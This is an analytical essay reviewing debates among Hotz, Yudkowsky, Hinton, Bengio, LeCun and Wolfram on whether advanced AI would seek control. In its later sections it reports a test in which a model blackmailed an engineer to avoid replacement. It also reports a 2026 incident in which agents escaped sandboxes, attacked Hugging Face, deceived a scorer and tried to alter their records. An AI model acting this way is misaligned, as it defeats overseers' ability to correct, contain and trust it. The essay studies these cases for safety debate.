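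Two AIs that expected to meet again could threaten to punish a betrayal. With these numbers, the threat never to cooperate again is enough to deter it if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. Hotz's claim was about the one-shot game, which is a reasonable model of a war in which the victim does not survive to retaliate, but a poor model of long-term trade.

Yudkowsky expected agreement because fighting wastes resources that both sides want. Very capable agents would therefore have a strong motive to escape the dilemma, and he thought they would be clever enough to succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already studied one way to do this, in which each agent is a program that can read the other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It never cooperates with a program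 that always defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, lets each complete the proof about the other. An AI that plays through such a program gains nothing by cheating, since a program that cheats gets 1 instead of 2.

Hotz was "99% sure" that complex real-world systems could not do this in the time available. He expected AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", huge tables of numbers about which nobody can prove much, and he considered this the crux of the whole debate. He added that source code was the last thing he would show someone he was negotiating with.

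Commenters on *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* looked for ways around both difficulties. One suggested that each AI could keep its own code secret and send a simple, readable program to negotiate for it. Another asked what would make the AIs respect the result, since each could send an honest-looking negotiator and break the deal later. An AI would also need to know that the code another AI shows is the code it runs. A third commenter proposed a timing test using a program that takes 10 seconds on the real hardware but would take 20 on the fastest simulation, so an answer within 10 seconds would show that the hardware isn't simulated.

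Hotz seems right that proof is unlikely, but AIs may not need it. Suppose B inspects A, predicts A's choice correctly with probability r, and then makes the choice it predicted. With the payoffs in the table, A expects 2r from keeping the agreement and 3 − 2r from breaking it, so A does better to keep it whenever r is above 75%. The weakness in this argument is that B would gain by breaking the agreement once it has predicted that A will keep it, so something must bind B to its policy. People use courts and reputations for this, and rival AIs might or might not have anything similar. The question is still open, so Hotz's 99% looks much too confident.

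### Would a divided enemy be harmless?

The argument about cooperation could weaken the claim that AIs would take over, because AIs that cannot cooperate may fail to overpower humanity. It does not weaken the claim that resources are useful to AIs. Hotz expected the AIs to fight one another over resources, which makes sense only if they have a use for them.

Late in the debate, Hotz argued that an AI able to guarantee another AI's behaviour would have solved alignment. He suggested that if alignment is impossible, the AIs cannot unite and people are safe. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could of course solve alignment. Even if that means people could solve it too, they may not do so in time.

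*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out that even if Hotz was right and the AIs could never trust one another, this would not make them friendly to people. An alliance against humanity also need not last. In a scenario that one commenter thought Hotz would accept, ten AIs join forces to defeat the humans, then nine of them turn on the tenth, and the betrayals continue after humanity has lost. Yudkowsky expected the AIs to turn on humans first because humans could build more superintelligences, which would be rivals to the existing ones.

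Hotz had said he would fight back with his own AI and other people. He developed this idea much further in his debate with Leahy, where it became a different claim, closer to LeCun's argument that good AI would defeat bad AI. Hotz said an AI a hundred times smarter than people could seize all of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but not if an equally powerful AI was guarding it. He therefore wanted developers to release AI openly, and would have supported a law against any organisation controlling more than half of the world's computing power, or perhaps even a fifth. Leahy objected that some weapons favour the attacker, and that if anyone could build a doomsday device in a kitchen, giving everyone the same tools would be fatal. Hotz said everyone was dead anyway in that case, and that he would rather die than live under the tyranny needed to prevent it.

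This defence works only if AIs stay loyal to their owners. Leahy asked why a power-seeking AI would not manipulate Hotz, who answered that he would treat it as an equal and "hope for the best". His two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if no powerful agent can trust another, Hotz cannot trust his own AI.

In his closing statement, Yudkowsky compared the hope of playing superintelligences off against each other to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that no arrangement of them would make humanity flourish, because none of them would want that. A commenter found it far from obvious that nobody could align any of them. Yudkowsky's reasoning would also rule out good results that do come from indifferent parties, such as a baker who cares nothing for her customers but feeds them because they can pay. His case against Hotz is therefore strongest where people have nothing left to offer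 or to threaten with.

Hotz thought AIs would take easier targets, such as Jupiter, before coming for him. When Patel asked what would happen after that, Hotz called it a problem for future generations. That could be a reason for Hotz not to worry about himself, but with that answer he conceded most of the existential risk.

### What viewers made of it

Hotz was glad, with some reason, to have "reached an empirical point of disagreement". Because he had granted so much, the two could argue about whether AIs would combine and whether that would be fatal, which LeCun and Yudkowsky had barely discussed. But Hotz identified cooperation as the crux only about 84 minutes into a 90-minute debate, which left little time to answer when Patel asked why being right about it would save anyone.

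Miessler, who found Yudkowsky's case compelling and thought Hotz had lost, complained that the two never isolated a disagreement and settled it before moving on. He also made a better argument for Hotz's side than most of Hotz's own. He wrote that early attempts by AI systems to do harm would probably be clumsy and visible, and imagined a wave of drone killings that shocked governments into passing new laws within days. This is a reason to think a slow rise in AI capabilities would be safer, provided that the early failures come from systems too weak to hide them.

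*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* accuses Hotz of reasoning that because things could turn out well, they definitely will. It also says that Yudkowsky argued without much skill and probably did not change Hotz's views. A commenter on *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz/Yudkowsky Debate* sided with Hotz on the bigger picture but thought Yudkowsky had won the point about the Landauer limit. Another commenter, who had expected human-level AI within one to three years, changed that estimate to something closer to ten because of something said in the last half hour of the debate.

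## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun in public dispute, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, AI risk also divided Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award, which the World Economic Forum likens to a Nobel Prize for computing, for their work on deep learning. Nearly all of today's AI relies on this method of training large neural networks. LeCun could question Yudkowsky's expertise because he had no PhD, but he could hardly dispute that Hinton and Bengio understood the technology.

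### Control as a subgoal

Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 and began to warn about the technology he had helped to create. In one explanation, reported by MIT Sloan, he said that people have built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, but AI systems do not. LeCun also believed this. Hinton feared that somebody would sooner or later give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and he noted that some, like ChatGPT, already had it. He said such a system would quickly realise that more control is "a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals".

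Hinton claimed that control is useful for achieving goals, and predicted that a system able to choose its own subgoals will choose control. A little control is harmless. For example, an AI that books holidays does better with access to a calendar and a credit card. Hinton said people would be in trouble if AI systems "get carried away", but this doesn't explain why a system would go from using a credit card to taking over a government. He needed either a goal big enough to make taking control worth the effort or a reason why taking control would be easy.

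In answer to Griffiths that June, LeCun said that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. This did not address Hinton's argument, which began by denying that AI has any such inborn motive. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a better reply from LeCun, who expected people to make AI safe by "iterative refinement", as they had with cars and aeroplanes. Getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people, he wrote, but "will not wipe out humanity".

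### Charges about motives

In late October 2023 the argument moved to X (formerly Twitter), where LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would protect their companies from open-source competitors. He told Hinton and Bengio that they were helping this campaign without meaning to. Hinton pointed out that he had left Google so he could speak freely.

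Whether control would be useful to a machine does not depend on who lobbies for what. Motives matter a little when people have to rely on an expert's word, but here each side's motives could be questioned. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its Llama models, and he had argued inside the company for doing so. In July 2024 Bengio made the opposite accusation in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, writing that the case for speeding up AI often comes from very rich people and from "corporate tech lobbies" with money at stake.

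Hinton was still making a similar charge in August 2026. Egan's *Godfather of AI* quotes him saying that companies investing in AI have "a vested interest" in telling people that it won't go rogue. LeCun had thought the leading companies gained by exaggerating the danger, whereas Hinton thought they gained by denying it. By the following month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were calling for slower development, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. That counts against Hinton's generalisation. Anyone who shares LeCun's suspicion could call these statements more lobbying, but executives who were sincerely alarmed would say the same things.

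The charges obscured a real question about whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download. Bengio wrote in 2024 that open release might well do more good than harm for the time being, because it lets academics study safety. LeCun gave the same reason a year later in a conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, recorded in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said it is very difficult to assess a system's safety without being able to run and modify it. So they largely agreed about current models, but Bengio worried about later ones, because nobody can repair or recall a model that strangers have already copied. He wanted elected governments, rather than chief executives, to decide when a model had become too dangerous to release.

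### Bengio's answers to the sceptics

Bengio wrote the 2024 essay after a year of debates, "many with my friend Yann LeCun", and in it he answers one type of sceptic at a time. His central premise is that "nobody currently knows" how to ensure that an AI with human-level or greater abilities would behave morally, or even as its developers intend. Because the stakes are so high, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about.

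He gives two reasons why an AI might try to preserve itself. The simpler one is that somebody gives it that goal, perhaps one of the few people who would welcome rule by AI. The goal could also arise as a side effect, either as an instrumental goal or through reward tampering. In reward tampering, a system trained to earn rewards seizes the mechanism that delivers them, and then has a reason to stop anyone from taking it back.

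The first reason challenges LeCun's 2023 claim that people would obviously design AI not to take over. Most people would, but Bengio's argument requires only a few exceptions. It also doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, since a machine built to dominate would already have that goal. Sceptics often reply that such a machine would fail because good people's AIs would outnumber it. Bengio answers that an AI can behave badly even if its owner means well, and that an attacker can choose a weapon that is slow to defend against. He thinks human attackers rarely use biological weapons partly because they fear the disease might kill them too, which would not deter a rogue AI.

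Bengio also does not expect people and a superintelligence to settle their differences by agreement. He writes that deals hold only while neither side can be confident enough of defeating the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a deal gives each side half of a resource, while a war would destroy a fifth of it and leave the winner with the rest. A side that cares only about the resource would then gain more on average by fighting if its chance of winning were above 62.5%. Two evenly matched sides would keep the peace, but a superintelligence that was nearly certain to win would fight unless it valued something besides the resource.

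Bengio's best argument is about safety rules, and it applies directly to LeCun's guardrails. An AI has a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, probably written in ordinary language. The problem arises when the AI can't easily achieve G while respecting every reasonable reading of S. It will then search for a reading that permits what G requires, as a company's lawyers do when they look for a way to raise profits within the letter of the law. Governments respond to the lawyers by closing the loophole, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do that with a superintelligence.

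This also answers Mitchell's point in Toronto that a superintelligent machine would know what people meant. Tax lawyers usually know exactly what the legislature meant, but they look for loopholes because their clients pay them to. A system that ranks plans by how well they achieve G has a similar incentive. An opponent could reply that developers might train the system to follow the spirit of S as well. That would solve the problem, but Bengio's premise is that nobody can yet do it reliably. He writes that engineers design how a system learns, not what it does, and that what it learns is too complex to inspect.

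Bengio also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should govern what we do. He cites a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher gave extinction-level harm a 5% chance, which is not tiny. But this reply works only for people who accept a similar figure, and Bengio concedes that such polls are not enough on their own to base policy on.

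In the essay, Bengio writes that dangerous goals "could emerge" and calls the arguments for this plausible, but he does not assert that AI will seek power. He had taken the same position a year earlier in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue in which he treated the relevant probabilities as unknown and suggested averaging the estimates of a panel of experts.

### An AI without goals

In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio argued for a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world but has no goals to pursue. A system that only answers questions would have no reason to preserve itself. In June he launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to build one. According to Fortune (2025), the system will give the probability that an answer is correct instead of a definitive answer, and will serve as a guardrail for AI agents that other people build.

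When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that it will cause serious harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that chance is above a certain limit. The limit would have to be very low. If it were 1%, an agent that took 300 independent actions, each just under the limit, would have about a 95% chance of causing serious harm at least once.

Bengio's plan also faces the objection he made to LeCun in 2019, that AI systems trained to judge other systems tend to be biased. He would presumably answer now that training a judge only to be accurate gives it less incentive to mislead anyone than training it to please people or to get things done. That seems right, but the judge could still be wrong, and a capable agent would be searching for plans that the judge wrongly approves.

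A bigger difficulty is that customers want agents. The abstract of another Bengio talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, mentions the commercial value of automating human tasks as one driver of progress. A company could also turn a truthful predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would make the most money and then taking that action. Bengio also calls for regulation, partly because showing that AI can be useful without goals wouldn't stop anyone from building AI that has them.

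### LeCun and the jetliner

Thompson had hoped to have LeCun and Hinton debate the risks on stage together in July 2025, but they appeared on consecutive days instead. Thompson asked LeCun why he was so confident that an AI would never act against its creator's interests.

LeCun replied that an objective-driven AI system would be "safe by construction" because it "can do nothing else" but accomplish its objective subject to its guardrails. He immediately added that how to design or train the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. The two statements are compatible because the construction guarantees that the system obeys its guardrails, not that the guardrails are the right ones. A system exploiting the loophole Bengio described would still be obeying them.

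*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* similarly concludes that the design LeCun set out in that paper could lead to AI that is controllable and kind, but only if someone solves a hard problem about the part of the system that contains its built-in costs. LeCun and his critic agree that this work remains to be done but disagree about how hard it is.

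LeCun expected AI safety to develop much as aviation safety had. He said an AI system was about as likely to endanger "at least some humans" as your next jetliner was to blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun answered that AI for medicine and driving also has to pass official tests, and that chatbots do not because their risk of major harm is small.

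Another problem is that the comparison supports LeCun only if the worst possible AI accident is about as contained as a plane crash, which Hinton and Bengio deny. If one flight in ten million ended in disaster and there were 100,000 flights a day, there would be a disaster about every 100 days. The world can bear that because a crash kills only the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, and investigators can find the cause before the next one, which would be impossible after an extinction.

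LeCun has not changed his view of how people will relate to AI. In Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), recorded in February 2026 after he had left Meta, he again compares AI systems to a leader's clever staff and says "they'll do our bidding". He has perhaps become more cautious about timing. In July 2025 he thought that AI might match people within a decade. Seven months later, when the moderator asked whether the smartest mind humanity has ever known would arrive in our lifetimes, he said "possibly not in mine", though that is a higher bar than matching people.

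LeCun also still thinks that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. According to Brown University (2026), he told an audience that AI needs world models to plan. He may well be right, but this does not support his side of the argument about safety. A system that plans better will also be better at noticing which subgoals are useful, which is what worried Hinton in 2023.

### "Maternal instincts"

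In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that technology companies were wrong to try to keep AI submissive. "That's not going to work", he said, because the machines would be much smarter than people and would find ways round it. He thought they might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton instead proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI systems, so that they would care about people even after surpassing them. Hinton said that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

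Hinton's prediction had become firmer since 2023, when he worried about what would follow if somebody gave AI the ability to set subgoals. He now said that smart AI systems "will very quickly develop two subgoals", to stay alive and to get more control, and that there was good reason to believe any AI agent would try to stay alive. This is a strong form of the prediction claim, and the press made it stronger. In the headline of Rogelberg (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, getting more control became "the technology's goal". That wording presents a means as an end and makes Hinton sound as if he believed in a drive to dominate.

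LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version" of what LeCun had been saying for years. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* reports that the two guardrails he considered essential were submission to humans and empathy. He would also add many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes one against swinging an arm near people, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife". LeCun compared these guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave animals.

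Hinton and LeCun finally seemed to agree, since both wanted AI systems to have protective motives from the start. The table shows how far they agreed and includes Bengio's position for comparison.

| | Hinton | LeCun | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should people build? | AI that cares for people as a mother does for her baby | AI that pursues set objectives under guardrails, including submission and empathy | AI without goals, which also checks AI agents |
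| What would an agent do without this protection? | Try to survive and gain control, and end up replacing people | Hurt people through carelessness, but not set out to dominate them | Perhaps try to survive and gain control |
| Does anyone know how to build it? | It is not clear how | Not yet, but it is feasible | Not yet |

Hinton and LeCun disagreed most about making AI submit to humans. Hinton had just told the conference that this would fail, and LeCun then listed submission as one of his two essential guardrails, alongside care. Submission and care can require different actions. A good mother does not let her child play in the road, however much he wants to. LeCun's guardrails would conflict whenever people wanted something that was bad for them, so LeCun would have to decide in advance which should take priority.

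They also disagreed about what happens if an AI lacks the protective motive. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me", Hinton said. LeCun's kitchen knife example shows that he did not think an objective alone was safe, but the harm he had in mind was an accident. He wanted guardrails to stop a machine from doing damage while pursuing a goal that people had given it, whereas Hinton thought the machine's care for people had to outweigh its own reasons for taking control. LeCun's view implies that people could improve a flawed guardrail after it led to injuries, while Hinton's implies that a flawed instinct may leave nobody able to correct it.

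Hinton and LeCun's most substantial agreement, which neither emphasised, was that nobody yet had a working method for making AI safe. Hinton said it was not clear to him how to build maternal instincts into AI, and LeCun had said the month before that the design of guardrails was unsolved. Bengio shared this premise. Hinton and LeCun drew different conclusions from it because LeCun still expected slow progress, with time to work on safety at each stage, whereas Hinton, according to Egan, expected AI to match people in five to 20 years.

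Hinton argued that caring machines would mostly not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. Omohundro and Bostrom used the same reasoning to explain why they expected AI systems to protect their goals, but Hinton applied it to a good goal instead of a bad one. This is a problem for his proposal, because a machine with a slightly wrong version of maternal love would protect that too. People would have to get the instinct right before the machine became too clever to correct.

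A baby also probably doesn't control its mother in the way that matters. It can make her get up at night, but she decides where they live and what they eat. Children eventually take over those decisions, whereas humanity might never do so. Hinton's "only good outcome" could therefore still count as an existential catastrophe, even if AI treated people kindly. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li came close to this objection when she told CNN that his was "the wrong way to frame it" and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Hinton could answer that people could never have stayed in charge of something much cleverer than themselves.

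LeCun's account of instincts also has a weakness. He noted that people are inclined to protect and befriend helpless animals of other species, even those they might otherwise eat. But people still eat a great many of these animals, and an instinct that usually doesn't stop them would be a poor safeguard for the helpless party.

### Models that resisted replacement

Until 2025 the dispute about prediction was almost entirely theoretical. Then researchers reported tests in which AI models resisted being switched off or replaced. In one test that Egan mentions, a model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, using an affair it had read about in an email. The testers had invented the affair for the test. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, said such results did not surprise him and that "this is not going to stop happening".

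Bengio took these findings seriously, and wrote that he had founded LawZero in response to evidence of growing "deception, cheating, lying, hacking, self-preservation" in the leading models. An alarming interpretation is that the model resorted to blackmail because being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal, which is also why Russell's coffee robot disables the human.

On a more modest reading, the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The testers chose the threat of replacement and put the compromising email where the model would find it. Mitchell had objected in 2023 that people had prompted GPT-4's famous lie about being human. That objection is weaker here because the model came up with the blackmail itself, but the human writing it was trained on includes many stories in which a character exploits a secret.

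In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Bengio allowed for both explanations. He wrote that survival and control are useful for almost any goal and are also pervasive themes in the text models learn from. If models mainly imitate, developers might reduce the behaviour by changing the training text, but behaviour that comes from planning should increase as models plan better, whatever text they were trained on. The abstract of Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* reports more deceptive and self-preserving behaviour as models improve at reasoning and planning. This somewhat favours the planning explanation, but better models are also better at playing a part, and researchers have been looking harder for the behaviour.

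### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents caused real damage in a setting that nobody had staged to test their motives. OpenAI had given many agents computer security exercises, each in its own closed environment. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the records. In their report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

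The report gives unusual detail about the agents' goals and methods. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they tried to get a passing score anyway by deceiving the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the main motive for the break-in seemed to be learning how the scorer worked in order to deceive it, rather than stealing the answers. The agents were also trying to get past a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

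None of these steps involves a wish to dominate or even to survive, so the incident supports the prediction claim but not the drive claim. The agents sought access, information and influence over their own assessment because these would help with a goal people had given them, and they joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. The report is limited because its investigators relied heavily on AI tools to sort through the records, tools they say are often unreliable, and because some of the activity was missing from their data.

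Several experts objected to the word "rogue". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He said its way out was to cheat. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism. They are right that the agents did not rebel, but people who worry about instrumental goals never said that machines would have to. Woodward's description also fits the coffee robot, which does what its owner asked.

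A better argument for being less alarmed is that the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had told the agents to break into software, had given many of them tasks with no honest solution, and was using at least one model that it described as highly persistent. An assistant that answers letters is under no such pressure. How reassuring this is depends on how often ordinary work will create similar pressure. Companies want persistent agents and will sometimes unknowingly give them impossible tasks.

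Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", called the agents amoral rather than evil and told CNN that "they didn't know they're cheating". He may be right that they were amoral, but the investigators' report, published later that month, makes it hard to believe that they didn't know they were cheating, because they had looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done.

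Bengio called the attack a "wake-up call" on LinkedIn, because it was a real case of behaviour that controlled tests had shown for months. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied that he was blaming the software for the company's failure. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* reports her argument that such behaviour is evidence about the developer's precautions, "not about an emergent will by the software". She feared that talk of what a model wants makes the harm look unavoidable and excuses the developer.

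Her warning about responsibility is a good one, but it does not contradict the prediction claim, which does not assume an emergent will. When a dam bursts, the water pressure and the builder's negligence both explain the flood. Bengio made much the same point in his September essay, where he wrote that he uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand, as one might say that a plant seeks sunlight, and does not mean to absolve the developers.

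The attack is also relevant to Hotz's 2023 argument that AIs could not trust one another enough to unite. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some risked their own passing scores by running experiments, without first proving anything about one another's code. But the agents had much the same aim, and some of those who took risks believed they had already failed. The attack shows that AIs can cooperate when their goals overlap, which Hotz could accept, but it is little evidence of whether they would keep a bargain that one of them could gain by breaking.

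The incident's implications for a takeover are less clear. The agents did not try to gain power over people in general, and the attack died down by itself after many of them stopped running on 12 July. The investigators did not know why so many had stopped at once. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July, a week later, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That delay gives some reason to doubt that developers will catch dangerous behaviour early, even though these agents were far too weak to threaten humanity.

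Hinton found the incidents of that summer "somewhat scary". Egan reports that Hinton expected AI to develop more complex intentions and become better able to escape control as it gets smarter, but stressed that nobody knows what will happen. One of the three investigators went further in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

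In his essay of 11 September, Bengio offered hypotheses about why agents misbehave and wrote that the behaviour could grow more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. Five days later, BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported him saying that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms. OpenAI did lose control of some of its agents for several days, but whether humanity is losing control of AI depends on whether the next such agents will be more capable and no easier to contain. Bengio's case that they will be is more careful in the essay than in the interview.

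## Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram, November 2024

Bengio compared an AI that "seeks" something to a plant that seeks sunlight, but the comparison does not settle when such language is accurate. The 2023 debates had not settled this either. Mitchell said in Toronto that AI systems have no desires, but nobody asked her what it would take for them to have some. In November 2024, Stephen Wolfram pressed Yudkowsky on that question at length.

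Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram talked for more than four hours, with no motion or vote, on Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe's podcast about AI and the philosophy of mind. Wolfram is a physicist, computer scientist and businessman who founded and runs Wolfram Research (Walker, *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*). He acknowledged that AI might be risky, but questioned whether it would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky feared.

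Going by the contents list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), the conversation went through roughly these stages:

| Time | Subjects | Claim they bore on |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:33 | Limits of intelligence, successors to humanity, consciousness | Takeover claim, indirectly |
| 0:33–1:21 | Ethics, personal identity, truth, quantum mechanics | None |
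| 1:21–1:35 | How an AI might perceive physics, what it could compute | Takeover claim, indirectly |
| 1:35–2:50 | Motives, agency, purpose, machine learning, predictability | Drive claim, then prediction claim |
| 2:50–4:10 | Specifying goals, unintended goals, extinction | Prediction claim |
| 4:10–4:19 | Experts' estimates of the risk, economics | Possibility claim |

Yudkowsky and Wolfram talked for more than an hour and a half before turning to what might motivate an AI, and for about three hours before asking directly how its goals could endanger people. No heading mentions the usefulness claim or the optimality claim.

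The early discussion of humanity's successors raised the question of whether human extinction would be bad, which none of the six claims covers. In *AI 90 the wall*, Mowshowitz writes that Wolfram seemed to be saying that extinction would be good because computation is what matters. Mowshowitz relied on somebody's live notes instead of the recording, so this is a paraphrase of a paraphrase, and Wolfram may only have been trying the idea out. Somebody who held this view could accept every factual claim Yudkowsky made and not be alarmed. But people can debate whether AI will kill everyone without first agreeing on how bad that would be.

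### Computational irreducibility

Within seven minutes the two were discussing computational irreducibility, one of Wolfram's central ideas. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by running it step by step. A clock is reducible, because anyone can work out where its minute hand will point in a million hours without waiting.

Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, which starts with a row of black and white cells and uses each row to produce the next. A new cell is black if exactly one of two things is true: the cell above and to its left is black, or at least one of the other two cells above it (directly above, and above to the right) is black. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows are:

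```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

The middle cells go 1, 1, 0, 1 and continue without any obvious pattern. At the time of the conversation, nobody knew a much quicker way to find the colour of the millionth middle cell than to compute the rows before it, though nobody had proved that there isn't one.

Wolfram used irreducibility to argue that intelligence has limits. However clever a machine is, it can't foresee every consequence of a plan that involves irreducible processes. This is a more general version of Hotz's point about encryption, and it counts against stories in which a superintelligence works everything out in advance and never makes a mistake. It weakens the takeover claim much less, because people face the same limit and a machine could still defeat them without perfect foresight.

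If the machine's behaviour is irreducible, its builders also cannot learn what it will do in every situation by inspecting it, and may have to run it to find out. That makes it harder to prove a powerful system safe, so irreducibility supports Yudkowsky's case at least as much as Wolfram's.

Computational irreducibility does not rule out Yudkowsky's confident prediction of disaster from superintelligence, because some facts about an irreducible process are easy to predict. It follows from Rule 30, for example, that the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, so it is 2,001 cells wide after 1,000 steps, and that its two end cells are always black. Similarly, a beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves, but she can predict from its record that she will lose. Yudkowsky still needed a comparable reason to expect disaster, which irreducibility does not provide. A commenter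 on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a LessWrong post, suspected that Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on irreducibility and complained that Wolfram kept coming back to it.

### Does water want to fall?

The questions Mowshowitz took from the live notes included what it means for one thing to want another and whether water wants to fall. These questions fit Wolfram's earlier work. In *A New Kind of Science*, he wrote that he goes much further than traditional science in removing purpose from the study of nature. He prefers to describe a system by the explicit rules it follows from one moment to the next, rather than by a condition it has to satisfy.

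Physicists can often describe the same event in terms of either mechanisms or goals. They can say that a ray of light bends on entering water by an amount that depends on its speed in air and in water, or that it takes the quickest route between two points. Both descriptions give the same path, and nobody concludes from the second that light has intentions. Similarly, a chess program can be described as wanting to win or as a set of instructions for turning positions into moves. On this view, a goal is a description that an observer finds convenient, and Yudkowsky would need to explain why we learn more from it about a machine than about a ray of light.

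Wolfram at first focused on what "wanting" is and whether the word treats machines as human, while Yudkowsky thought the question that mattered was what would happen to people. Wolfram eventually accepted a more abstract way of talking, about systems that steer towards goals. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, by a listener who expects powerful AI to kill everyone, gives the fullest account of how the two moved past this disagreement. The listener thought they could have done so much sooner by picking out whatever steers the world towards certain outcomes and asking whether people would like those outcomes.

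Steering is easier to test than wanting. Dammed water collects behind the dam and never climbs a small hill to reach a longer drop on the far side. A chess program, by contrast, will sacrifice its queen to reach checkmate, and if its opponent prevents that checkmate, it looks for another. Similarly, a delivery robot might be able to leave its parcel in any of 100 rooms but end up in the same one on all 20 trips, despite starting from different places and finding different corridors blocked. A robot wandering at random would practically never do that, and this difference doesn't depend on how anyone describes the robot. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 also steered in this sense, because they looked for other ways to get a passing score when they could not get one honestly.

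But suppose the robot always goes to room 12, which is also the only room with a red door. Its 20 trips fit the goal of reaching room 12 and the goal of reaching a red door equally well. If someone moves the red door to another room, nobody can tell from those trips which room the robot will choose. Trainers made the same mistake with the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, because the two goals had gone together in training.

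So Wolfram had a point. The robot will do something definite once the doors change, but observers who have seen only the 20 trips can describe its goal in more than one way, and some of those descriptions will turn out to be wrong. This matters for the prediction claim, which is about untested situations, including ones in which a system could take power.

### Would an unintended goal be deadly?

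According to the listener, Wolfram got to this problem by his own route. Somewhere in the second hour, he began to ask how small accidental quirks in a machine-learning algorithm could produce unwanted behaviour later. This led him to the general idea that an AI will probably have at least one subgoal that nobody intended. After about three hours and 20 minutes, he and Yudkowsky came to inner optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded.

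The second half of the case for the prediction claim is that a system with an unintended goal would probably harm people in pursuing it. Yudkowsky and Wolfram disagreed about this. Wolfram compared the range of possible goals to the range of possible mollusc shells, each of which ends up with some role in its environment. He did not share Yudkowsky's intuition that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any goal would kill everyone.

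The comparison with molluscs is too comforting. Molluscs with very different shells can live side by side partly because none of them can take over the sea. It also wouldn't be enough for the average goal to be harmless. If 1% of unintended goals were deadly, and developers built 200 systems with independent goals, there would be an 87% chance that at least one had a deadly goal, though that system would still have to be capable enough to act on it. Yudkowsky could not simply assume the 1% figure, however, because developers do not pick goals at random.

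Mowshowitz thought Wolfram had also given a good answer to people who demand an exact extinction scenario. If computation just does what it does, most of the results will be things people don't care about, as in nature. This explains why an AI might be indifferent to people. The argument for extinction also needs the usefulness claim and a reason to think the machine would find taking power worth the trouble.

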